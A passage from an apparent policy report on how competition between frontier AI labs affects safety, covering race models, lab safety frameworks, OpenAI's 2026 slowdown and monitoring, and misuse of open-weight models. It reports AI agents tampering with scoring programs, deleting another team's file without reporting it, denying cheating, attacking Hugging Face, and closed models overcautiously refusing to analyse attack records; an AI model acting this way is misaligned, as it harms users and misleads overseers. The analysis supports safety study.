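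This is probably because extra speed changes the arrival date by less when AGI is already close. If AGI is ten years away, going 10 per cent faster brings it about eleven months closer. If it is five years away, the same increase brings it less than six months closer. In a small market, where companies want AGI to arrive early, they therefore gain less from speed and have more of the extra resources left for safety. In a crowded market, companies would prefer AGI to arrive later, which is part of why they limit their speed. When their rivals have more resources, slowing down delays AGI by less, so they have less reason to do it.

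A government that gives every lab cheap computing power could therefore reduce the risk in a race between two labs but increase it in a race between ten. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. But adding a public project that put safety before speed could help, by offering a safer route to AGI and leading private companies to be more cautious. The effect of a new lab thus depends on how it behaves and on how many labs already exist.

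The assumption of a fixed pool of resources is the weakest part of this argument. xAI joined the frontier by raising new money, not by dividing up an existing lab, and the industry's total spending has grown every year. The assumption is more realistic over a year or two, because chip factories take years to build, so most of the chips a new lab gets in that time are ones another lab could have had.

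### What it costs a lab to wait a month

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan assumes instead that each new lab brings its own computing power. The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable. It uses another 5 per cent for safety research and the rest to serve customers.

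Danger comes from using powerful models and from training stronger ones that nobody yet understands. Safety knowledge builds up over time and reduces both dangers. If the labs slow down, they know more when they reach each level of capability, but they also spend longer at that level. Gan calls the net benefit the value of a month, *V*. If *V* is 3 per cent, one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.03. That would cut the chance of catastrophe by almost 3 percentage points if the chance started small, but by less than 1 point if it started at 75 per cent.

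Suppose one of *N* identical labs is deciding whether to arrive a month later than planned. It produces only 1/*N* of the industry's hazard, so waiting alone lowers the hazard by *V*/*N*. Waiting has two costs:

- The lab receives everything a month later. If *r* is its monthly discount rate, this costs it a fraction *r* of what it expects to gain.
- The lab is less likely to win the commercial prize. This costs it a fraction κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*, where κ measures the value of a head start, as before, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. The rest is what they would be worth without the prize.

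With three labs and Gan's κ of 0.075, a month's delay lowers a lab's chance of winning by a twentieth, from 33.3 to about 31.7 per cent. Because the prize is half of what the labs stand to gain, the lab loses about 2.5 per cent of its expected value.

The lab will wait if the benefit is at least as large as the two costs together:

*V*/*N* ≥ *r* + κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*

Multiplying by *N* gives

*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

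With *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25 per cent, κ = 7.5 per cent and π = 0.5, the right-hand side is about 8.3 per cent a month. Discounting accounts for 0.25 points of this. Another 0.5 points come from the hazard externality, which is the risk that a lab creates for others and therefore ignores. The remaining 7.5 points come from the contest for the prize.

If a common rule makes all the labs wait together, the hazard falls by the full *V* and no lab loses ground to another. The labs then gain from waiting whenever *V* is at least *r*, or 0.25 per cent. Although no lab would delay alone for a month to lower the hazard by 3 per cent, the delay is well worth it if they all wait.

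The threshold rises with the number of labs, from 5.0 per cent a month with two to 8.3 with three and 10.6 with four. When there are more labs, each one ignores a larger part of the hazard and has more rivals from which to win the prize.

### From two labs to four

Gan calculates how fast the labs would go and how likely a catastrophe would be.

| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
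|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may delay AI by at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The row for three labs is an assumption, so these are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from an example by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, and assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability. Gan then set κ at the value that would make three labs choose this speed. The other rows show how the labs would behave if that scenario were correct.

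The row for four labs is also unrealistic, because the labs spend 95 per cent of their computing power on capability and 5 per cent on safety, leaving none for customers. They can do this in the model because customer revenue during the takeoff doesn't count towards what they stand to gain. A real lab needs that revenue to pay for its chips, so a fourth lab would probably not push the others this far. The rise from 75 to 81 per cent is therefore a poor guide to the effect of adding a lab.

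The 6 per cent figure depends on almost completely halting capability research for nearly six years. A rule that could delay AI by only a year would leave the risk at 47 per cent, not much lower than in a race between two labs.

Halving κ, so that a head start is worth half as much, reduces the risk with three labs from 75 to 49 per cent. Removing one lab reduces it slightly less. In this model, making it easier for customers to switch to a better product that comes out later could therefore improve safety as much as a merger would, without reducing the number of suppliers.

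Gan also tried a lower risk of 25 per cent for the three-lab race. The labs' threshold for waiting falls to 1.7 per cent a month, which is still about seven times the threshold under a common rule. If the risk is only 10 per cent, a month's delay is worth so little that labs would spend more than half their computing power on capability even without a prize. Median estimates in general surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 per cent, though Gan argues that the risk should be higher for a full-speed takeoff. If the survey estimates did apply to a takeoff, competition between labs would matter much less than the model's main results suggest.

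The table also assumes that three labs working at a given pace create the same total hazard as two, so adding a third changes only the labs' incentives. In another version, each lab adds a fixed amount of hazard. The threshold for waiting then peaks at 8.3 per cent with three labs and falls to about 8.0 with four and 7.5 with five, so individual labs may slow down slightly as a fourth and fifth join. The total risk still rises in each case Gan calculated, from one lab to five, because there are more labs that could cause a catastrophe.

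### If every lab published its findings at once

Gan proves that the race would disappear if every lab immediately published everything it learned about capability. All the labs would then share one frontier, so none could arrive before the others, and each would have the same chance of winning the prize however hard it worked.

The hazard externality would disappear as well. A lab that cut back its research would slow the shared frontier only a little, because it does only 1/*N* of the work. But its small share would reduce the benefit and the cost of cutting back equally, so the lab would compare the whole value of a month with its own discount rate. It would wait if *V* ≥ *r*, the same condition as under a common rule.

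Gan gives three reasons why this would not fully work in practice. First, labs publish late, which lets them keep a head start. With κ at 0.075, a three-month delay would still multiply a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.25. Second, labs keep some research private, and a lab that read everyone else's findings while hiding its own could get ahead. Third, foreign rivals, which the model leaves out, could use the published findings.

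The theorem gives less support to open-weight models than it might seem to. A lab that releases weights gives away a finished AI model, but often not the methods, data and failed experiments behind it. Openness also makes AI safer in the theorem's mathematical model by making progress extremely slow, while most supporters of open AI hope openness will speed it up. Labs that can't get ahead in that model put only 0.06 per cent of their computing power into capability.

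### One careful lab, or six promises

A lab that slows down alone reduces risk much less than a rule that applies to all labs. In Gan's three-lab race, if one lab cuts its capability research to 0.06 per cent of its computing power, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction if all three labs made the same cut. If the first lab cuts only to 10 per cent, the risk falls to 68 per cent.

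Gan shows that rivals slow down in response to a small cut only if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what a lab would be worth without it, where *N* is the number of labs. If the prize is worth less than that, they speed up, and if it is worth exactly that much, they stay as they are. With two labs, any prize is large enough. With three, it has to be worth more than three times what a lab would be worth without it, and with four, more than eight times.

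Gan's condition limits a more hopeful result from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. In their model, a company that convincingly commits to more safety work leads its competitors to slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. Gan's condition suggests that a careful lab influences its rivals most when it has few of them. A bigger field therefore makes each lab hurry more and may also weaken a careful lab's influence on the others.

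Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Each company promised to monitor its models' abilities and alignment, and to have an internal team check that these controls work. An outside auditor and an independent board committee provide further oversight. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. It also does not address how fast the companies may go, so in Gan's model they have as much reason to race as before.

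The accord could still make the race less dangerous. If audits led every lab to raise the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the risk would fall from 75 to 54 per cent. That is slightly lower than the risk if one lab almost stopped its research, but far above the 4 per cent expected if labs devoted the same share to safety under a common rule.

Labs would respond to safer technology by speeding up development. If safety research became 25 per cent more productive and labs kept spending the same on capability, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. But labs would raise their spending on capability from 50 to 61 per cent, so the risk would fall only to 66 per cent, and about a quarter of the improvement would be lost. Gan does not model how well the audits would work.

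### Releasing too early, or waiting for someone else

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies the decision to release a finished product. Two companies can each release a model now or spend a period testing it first. A safe model makes a profit, while an unsafe one causes harm, and the company must then pay damages for part of that harm and withdraw the model. A company that releases first keeps more than half of the market when its rival releases its own model.

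Suppose the whole market is worth $100 million in profit per period, and there is a 40 per cent chance that releasing a model will lead to $200 million in damages. The companies' technologies are so similar that either both models are safe or neither is. If both companies release at once, they share the market and the damages equally. Choi and colleagues' formulas give the following expected profits over two periods, if both periods count equally.

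| What the companies do | Tests catch every unsafe model; first company keeps 90% of the market | Tests catch 80% of unsafe models; first company keeps 55% of the market |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait and test | $30m each | $15.6m each |
| Both release now | $20m each | $20m each |
| Only one releases now | $34m for that company, $6m for its rival | $13m for that company, $27m for its rival |

In the first case, if both companies wait, they release only safe models, and each has a 60 per cent chance of earning $50 million, for an expected profit of $30 million. A company that releases alone expects to lose $20 million in the first period but has a 60 per cent chance of keeping $90 million of profit in the second, so its expected profit is $34 million. If its rival releases, a company earns $20 million by releasing too and $6 million by waiting. Each company therefore releases regardless of what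 the other does, although both would earn more if both waited, which Choi and colleagues call a race to the bottom.

Whether the companies race depends on how much of the market the first one keeps. If it kept only 75 per cent, releasing alone would earn it $25 million, less than the $30 million it would earn if both waited. But a company that expected its rival to release would still do so, because it would earn $20 million by releasing and only $15 million by waiting. The companies could therefore start a race that neither wanted, each fearing that the other would release first. If the first company kept only 60 per cent, each company would earn more by waiting, whatever its rival did.

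Similar technology makes the race worse because if one company's model is safe, its rival's will be too, and the two will compete for customers. If their technologies were unrelated, a company that waited would have a 24 per cent chance that its own model was safe and its rival's was not, and it could then take the whole market however late it released. In the first case in the table, a company with technology unrelated to its rival's would earn about $36 million by releasing alone and $42 million if both waited, so neither would want to release first.

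The second case in the table leads to the opposite problem. Tests are less reliable, so a company can learn more from a rival's release, and being first is worth little. Each company would most like its rival to go first, because it would then learn from the rival's release whether the technology was safe and earn $27 million. But a company that goes first earns only $13 million, so both wait and earn $15.6 million each, when they would earn $20 million each if both released.

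Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, judging entry only by the companies' profits. They also show that the public is best off if neither company releases early, provided that a catastrophe would do enough harm to society and later benefits don't count for much more than present ones. In that case, the companies' reluctance to go first protects the public.

### Making companies pay for the harm

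Because the company that causes the harm pays damages, Choi and colleagues can also work out how large the damages should be. If a safe model gives the company a profit of 1 and its customers a benefit of *C*, and an unsafe one does harm *D*, the damages *L* should be

*L* = *D*/(1 + *C*).

A company that keeps a third of a model's benefits should pay for a third of the harm it might do. If the company paid for all the harm but kept only some of the benefits, it would hold back models worth releasing.

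Under this formula, if competition in a commodity market reduces a lab's share of the benefits from a third to a twentieth, the right level of damages also falls from a third of the harm to a twentieth. For very large catastrophes, even partial damages may be more than a lab can pay, and damages that a lab could never pay do little to deter it. A third of a $3 trillion catastrophe is $1 trillion, which is more than the $965 billion valuation of Anthropic that PitchBook examined.

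Damages set by this formula make the two companies' joint interest match the public's, but each may still gain by releasing before the other. Higher damages could remove that incentive. In the first case in the table, raising them from $200 million to $300 million would make waiting the better choice for each company, whatever its rival did. But damages above the formula's level might also keep useful models off the market.

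Choi and colleagues therefore suggest making it less valuable to be first and encouraging labs to use more varied technology. They think public support for open-weight models would help reduce the advantage of being first, and computing power for university researchers would help increase variety. These aims can conflict, because companies that adapt the same open-weight model may build systems with the same faults. If such policies aren't enough, Choi and colleagues think direct regulation of risky releases, as in the European Union's AI Act, may be justified.

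Choi and colleagues' model has two important limits. It assumes that a company can stop the harm by withdrawing an unsafe AI, which would not be possible if the weights had been published or the AI had escaped the company's control. It also assumes that companies choose only when to release an AI, not how much to spend on making it safe. The researchers name safety spending as the next thing to study.

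### How far the results depend on the assumptions

The finding that more labs mean more risk holds both when labs divide a fixed pool of resources (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues) and when each lab brings its own computing power (Gan). Choi and colleagues analyse a single developer as well as a pair, but they measure the effect of competition by comparing two companies that compete with two that coordinate, so they don't test the effect of adding a lab. Fernández Domingos and Han don't test it either, because their volunteers always raced in pairs. The case against extra labs is therefore almost entirely theoretical, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how much danger one more lab adds.

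The models differ on whether greater danger makes companies stop. In Choi and colleagues' model it does, because a company that releases an unsafe product has to pay damages. When they set damages equal to the profit from a safe product and give both periods equal weight, neither company releases early if the chance that its product is unsafe is above about 73 per cent. In the other two models, a catastrophe hurts every company whoever causes it, so staying out of the race offers no protection. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes this argument to an extreme: the size of the catastrophe has no effect on the race because it lowers every competitor's expected payoff by the same amount.

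Each description fits some AI accidents. If a model deletes a customer's files, its developer loses business to rivals. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues, as Frazier does, that competition should make labs invest in preventing many such accidents. It also argues that AI companies neglect research into catastrophic risks. Extra competitors could therefore make AI more reliable in everyday use while making a catastrophe more likely.

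Even customers who care about safety can encourage a race. Choi and colleagues point out that the first company's larger market share may come partly from having a product that has already proved safe. But in their model, a company can gain that advantage only by releasing its product before anyone knows whether it is safe.

In all three models, the danger comes from AI that its own developer failed to make safe. None of them deals separately with people who deliberately misuse an AI system that works as its developer intended. More labs would give such people more suppliers, and full publication of findings, which Gan analyses, would help them too. The models also leave out the defenders who would benefit from more suppliers.

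Labs in these models can't watch each other and adjust their speed as a race goes on. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two labs that can, and find that both labs may pause without government help, as long as their capabilities are not too far beyond what is safe. This works less well when labs can hide their progress. Gan's figures may therefore overstate how fast two labs would race if each could see what the other was doing.

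What buyers gain from competition is also mostly missing. Gan leaves it out. Choi and colleagues' main model includes a benefit to customers but assumes that competition doesn't lower prices. When they let competition reduce profits slightly, a race to the bottom becomes more likely in some conditions, because the companies' joint interest in waiting grows faster than either company's own. In other conditions, a race driven by fear of missing out becomes less likely.

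Prices matter when a government is deciding whether to let two of three leading labs merge. In the earlier contract-checking example, two identical labs were enough to bring the price down from $10 to the $1 running cost. A merger that left two equal labs might therefore cost buyers little while weakening the race. A second merger would be much worse for buyers, because the last lab could charge $10 again. The first merger would also be risky for them, since two labs can agree to keep prices high more easily than three can.

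## What labs have done about safety under competition

Some labs have put in writing that their precautions depend on what their rivals do. This is the most direct evidence for the race models, because the labs themselves cite competition as a reason to take fewer precautions. Most other evidence about labs' conduct is harder to interpret, since a lab may shorten tests or pause training for reasons unrelated to its rivals.

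### Promises that depend on rivals

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers models that could help cause severe harm, for example through biological weapons or cyberattacks. A model that reaches the "High" threshold must have adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" must also have them during development. But if another developer builds or releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires.

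Before weakening its safeguards under the clause, OpenAI must confirm what the rival has done and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and share information to prove it.

There is a reasonable argument for such a clause. Suppose 100 people want help with a cyberattack, and a rival's model will help all of them just as well as OpenAI's could. OpenAI's safeguards prevent almost nothing, though they may hinder honest customers. The argument is weaker if the rival's model is less capable. If 20 of the 100 would fail with the rival's model but succeed with OpenAI's if it had no safeguards, the safeguards still stop those 20.

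OpenAI says that if it relaxed its safeguards in response to a less careful rival, it would still stay more protective than that rival "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". If every lab followed this rule, none could start such a race, because each could relax its safeguards only in response to a less careful rival, and never to that rival's level. But one lab without the rule could lead the others to lower their safeguards to just above its own, as long as each judged that the overall risk had barely changed.

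Rivals can also influence OpenAI less visibly, in its ordinary release decisions. When its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff, judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers, among other things, the risk that other companies' models already create. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but it may summarise or redact that reasoning where necessary, so a rival's influence could be hard to see.

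OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the new version, stated the clause more simply as "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this line. The clause apparently still applied in September 2026, because OpenAI's *Path to Astra* linked to the 2025 announcement when it rated a model called Astra as the company's first to reach the Critical threshold. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that threshold, and was rewriting it by September.

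The law may limit how far a lab can relax its safety standards. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with Californian and European rules, and the framework commits the company not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. The commitment makes no exception for when rivals are careless, although OpenAI itself decides what level is acceptable.

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework similarly makes the company's adoption of some protections depend on whether other developers adopt them. Anthropic went further in February 2026 and dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

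In November, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signatories objected that Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the February decision. Anthropic gave up its promise without waiting for a rival to act, whereas OpenAI's clause applies only after a rival has acted.

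Anthropic's decision is the clearest case of a lab weakening a safety commitment and giving competition as the reason, but competition may not be the whole explanation. Pausing would cost a company revenue, so one that wants to grow would be tempted to drop a promise to pause even if it had only one weak competitor. Blaming rivals is also more flattering than admitting that the promise was too expensive. Still, Anthropic's stated reason is at least consistent with Amodei's later call for a slowdown that would bind the other labs too.

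### How long labs test their models

There is little documented evidence on how long labs spend testing models for safety. SemiAnalysis's figures cover how long OpenAI and Anthropic held back finished models and how often they release new ones, but not how much of that time they spent on safety tests.

In April 2025 The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. If the reports were right, competition is an obvious explanation, since OpenAI had lost most of its lead by then. But OpenAI said at the time that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that it had built automated tests to keep up with this "faster cadence". Smaller improvements may need less testing, and automation can make some tests faster.

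Competition may be driving the faster cadence. If so, automated testing is partly a way of coping with the race and should not be treated as a separate cause. The effect on safety depends on whether the quicker tests find as much as the slower ones did. OpenAI has reserved in-depth expert reviews for cases that seem to need them, but it has not published a comparison of the quicker and slower tests.

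Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, show mathematically what a lab loses by testing less. They rank dangers on a single scale, on which a model's true level is *y*ₜ and the level that should trigger action is *y*\*. A test can reveal a danger only if the model is capable of it, so the highest danger that the tests find is a lower limit on the true one. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, with sensitivity *r*, the chance of missing that a model has passed the threshold is

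exp(−*r*(*y*ₜ − *y*\*)).

If the tests' sensitivity, *r*, is 1 and a model is one unit past the threshold, the tests miss this 37 per cent of the time. If *r* is 0.5, they miss it 61 per cent of the time. Models travel an average of 1/*r* units past the threshold before anyone notices, so halving the sensitivity doubles that distance from one unit to two. Faster progress makes the delay more dangerous because models cover each unit in less time.

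In simulations, competition between labs makes this worse, either because nobody builds up enough testing or because labs don't act on what the tests find. This theoretical result doesn't establish that any lab has tested too little.

Accounts of what happens inside labs can also conflict. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI said the team remained. Even if the newspaper was right, moving safety staff into other teams could weaken their work or bring them closer to the people who train the models.

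### OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026

Anthropic's Project Glasswing delayed a product, but OpenAI's response to two events in the summer of 2026 slowed research as well. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. On 7 August, the company said it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Astra had played no part in the July attack. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

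OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it studied smaller ones. Many other experiments with Astra had to wait until OpenAI could move them to more secure computers.

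Before the attack, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the training runs and experiments it considered most dangerous, and had not monitored every one in which a model could use tools. Under the new system, detectors examine a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The most serious alerts go to staff, who are expected to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

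OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. A lab with 120 chips for running experiments would therefore have 100 for the experiments and 20 for monitoring, while a rival that didn't monitor could use all 120 for experiments. Race models predict that a lab will avoid giving up computing power in this way. But a monopolist also has a reason to save chips, so competition may not have caused the earlier gaps in monitoring.

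The slowdown is evidence against the simplest version of the race argument, in which a lab with close rivals never stops. It conflicts less with the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a lab with a small lead takes small precautions. The top American labs were about two months apart in the spring, so a two-week pause would have used up a quarter of a typical lead. The hold on the largest run is stronger evidence of caution, because OpenAI set no end date when it announced the slowdown.

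It is also hard to tell what OpenAI would have done without the attack. Its own models had just shown that they could break into another company, and a second attack could have been disastrous for business. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company said its new measures were not simply a reaction. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke of an urgent need to prepare for similar developments outside OpenAI. In this case, rivals' progress was a reason to do more work on security, an effect that the race models leave out.

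### Whether the leaders' models behave better

If being behind makes labs careless, followers' models should behave worse than leaders'. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security start-up Gray Swan launched in December 2026, allows a rough comparison. One of its tests measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and runs each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

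Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
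| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives the figures for Anthropic, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven of the 20 places. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Zhipu and Moonshot were among the worst. At first sight this fits the case for a clear lead, since models from two of the top labs cheated least and those from developers trying to catch up cheated much more.

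Google's results make that reading doubtful. Its models range from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent, a spread of almost 55 points, even though the company faces the same rivals and has the same safety policies for all of them. Its best model is only about 7 points worse than OpenAI's. The type and generation of a model therefore seem to matter far more than which company made it, and a ranking of companies depends heavily on which of their models Gray Swan tested.

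Competition could still explain part of the difference in how often Google's models cheat. Flash is Google's name for its faster, cheaper models, and buyers of cheap models probably care more about price, which leaves less money for making the models reliable. But GPT-6.2 Sol is also cheaper than OpenAI's flagship and hardly ever cheated, so a low price evidently does not force a developer to sell a model that cheats.

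The newest models rank in a similar order on safeguards against misuse. In Gray Swan's tests, a single attempt to trick a model into helping with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4 per cent of the time for GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3 per cent for GPT-6.2 Sol and 5.7 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the rates were 2.9, 3.3 and 6.2 per cent.

OpenAI's good scores came four months after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In August it had said it was training its models more intensively not to exploit weaknesses in how it graded them, so the scores may partly reflect its response to that failure. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private, which makes it hard for a developer to train on them, but a model might still behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

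An earlier test was less flattering to the leaders. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave five frontier models cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported in July that all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked. The tasks were different from Gray Swan's, so the two results do not show that models improved between July and December.

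### Whether buyers, insurers and investors reward safety

Competition could make labs more careful if customers paid for safety. In the contract-checking example, a check is worth $10 if the model does it honestly and, we assume, nothing if it cheats. At the cheating rates Gray Swan found, a check by GPT-6.2 Astra would be worth $9.92 on average and one by Gemini 4 Neon $9.20. If the models were otherwise equal and cost the same to run, OpenAI could charge 72 cents more per check. Real cheating rates are probably lower, because Gray Swan designed its scenarios to reveal cheating, but a lab can still profit from a more honest model.

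Like the mechanism Frazier describes, this works only if buyers can compare models, and it works best for harm that falls on the buyer, such as the deleted file. Until recently buyers had little to compare, because most public information about a model's safety came from its developer. Gray Swan hopes its tracker will help companies weigh the risks of different models, but the tracker is too new to have affected sales.

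The sales figures show little sign of customers leaving over safety. OpenAI's revenue grew by almost half in the third quarter of 2026, when its agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's grew at almost the same rate. OpenAI had cut its prices, so it might have grown even faster without the attack. Anthropic is also an imperfect comparison, because it had found that its own models had broken into real systems during tests. But if many customers had left OpenAI in alarm, the effect should have been visible.

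In one documented case, safeguards drove a buyer away. When closed models refused to analyse the records of the attack on Hugging Face, the company's staff switched to Zhipu's open-weight model. They had a good reason, and the safeguards were working badly. The case still illustrates how a lab can lose business by being cautious, because customers notice the requests a model refuses more readily than the disasters it prevents.

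Insurers could reward safety that customers don't see. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a 2025 paper by Cristian Trout of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, describes how an insurer can charge careful labs less, inspect their work, refuse to cover reckless ones, or pay for safety research that helps all its clients. Suppose a lab has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage, and its insurer charges the expected cost of $10 million. If better monitoring halves the risk and the insurer lowers the price to match, the lab can spend up to $5 million a year on that monitoring without losing money.

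Insurance can also make a lab less careful, since someone else will pay for its accidents. Trout argues that insurers reduce harm only when their checks outweigh this effect, and that they have often failed to do so. Some have competed for customers by setting prices too low, much as labs may compete by neglecting safety. He therefore favours a single specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by the AI companies, to cover catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. He doesn't expect one to appear unless governments require labs to buy the cover. His employer works in AI insurance, so he has an interest in the idea.

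Investors have an interest in avoiding disasters that could destroy a company. But they don't seem to have punished Anthropic for giving up its promise to pause, as it has since sought a valuation above $965 billion. This is weak evidence, because rapid revenue growth could easily outweigh any concern about safety.

Outside inspections are the best sign that competition can spread good practice. In November, soon after METR's stay at Anthropic, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside OpenAI to evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. This is what Amodei's "Race to the Top" would predict. But OpenAI also had its own reasons to invite inspectors after the summer's events, so it might have done so without Anthropic's example.

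### What would separate competition from other causes

Nobody can observe whether a lab would have been more careful in 2026 if it had been the only one at the frontier. Comparing a lab with its own past doesn't solve the problem, because too much else has changed. Suppose a lab tested its models for 200 days when it had no close rival and for 100 days after one appeared. Competition might have had no effect if automation had halved the time the same tests took. But if more capable models needed twice as much testing, competition might have cut testing by more than half relative to what the models needed.

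Labs' own documents show that they treat rivals' behaviour as a reason to relax their rules. If OpenAI ever used its clause allowing this, it would have to say so, and that would be direct evidence of competition lowering a particular safeguard. The slowdown in August shows that a lab with close rivals can still stop some of its most important work for a time. We can't infer from either the documents or the slowdown how much safer AI would be with fewer labs.

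A better test would use events that change the competition without changing the model under test. If a rival released a surprisingly good model while a lab was testing its own, researchers could compare how long the lab had planned to test with how long testing actually took. They would need many such cases, and labs don't publish their testing schedules. Inspectors working inside the labs could record the planned dates before anyone knows what rivals will do.

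## Misuse of widely available models and abuse of concentrated ones

The race models leave out the harm AI can do while working exactly as its users want, for example when criminals use it to break into a hospital's computers or a president uses it to stay in power illegally. The criminals gain from diffusion, the spread of powerful AI models to everyone, while the president gains when nobody else has models as good. The table compares the main dangers.

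| Danger | Main cause | How likely | How severe | Reversible? | Who can respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Diffusion | Already happening | Usually limited, but could stop hospitals or power grids | Mostly, except for stolen secrets and deaths | Everyone who makes or runs software |
| Biological attack | Diffusion | Unknown | Possibly millions of deaths | No | Health authorities, and firms that sell DNA |
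| One faulty model failing everywhere | Concentration | Has happened with other software | Depends on which services use the model | Usually, within days | Mainly the supplier |
| Loss of access | Concentration | Happened in June 2026 | Mostly economic | Yes | Customers who have another supplier |
| Coup | Concentration | No known case | Loss of self-government | Perhaps not | Courts, officials and soldiers, unless AI has replaced them |

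### What a lab gives up by publishing weights

As the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, improve its safeguards or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights loses these options permanently, and users can often remove the safeguards it trained into the model.

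Zhipu ran into this problem with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model it announced in August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu delayed publishing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because it thought the model was so good at exploiting security flaws. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques still got past the safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. That study was published for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, but outside researchers had similar experiences. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports no refusals from GLM-5.3 in attack experiments for Epoch AI. AISI found that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of earlier open models.

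Some harms are irreversible even when a model is closed. A lab can ban a criminal but can't delete an attack program the criminal has already written with its model. If thieves copied a closed model's weights, the loss would be as permanent as if the lab had published them.

Criminals already use AI, though it is often unclear which models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that in June 2026 hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around GLM-5.2's safeguards. A month earlier, according to Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026), Google had found a criminal group's exploit for a previously unknown flaw. Google concluded that the group had probably used AI to write the exploit, but didn't think it had used Gemini. Closed models can also help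 violent groups. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) mentions that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria were planning attacks mostly with closed models.

### How long defenders have

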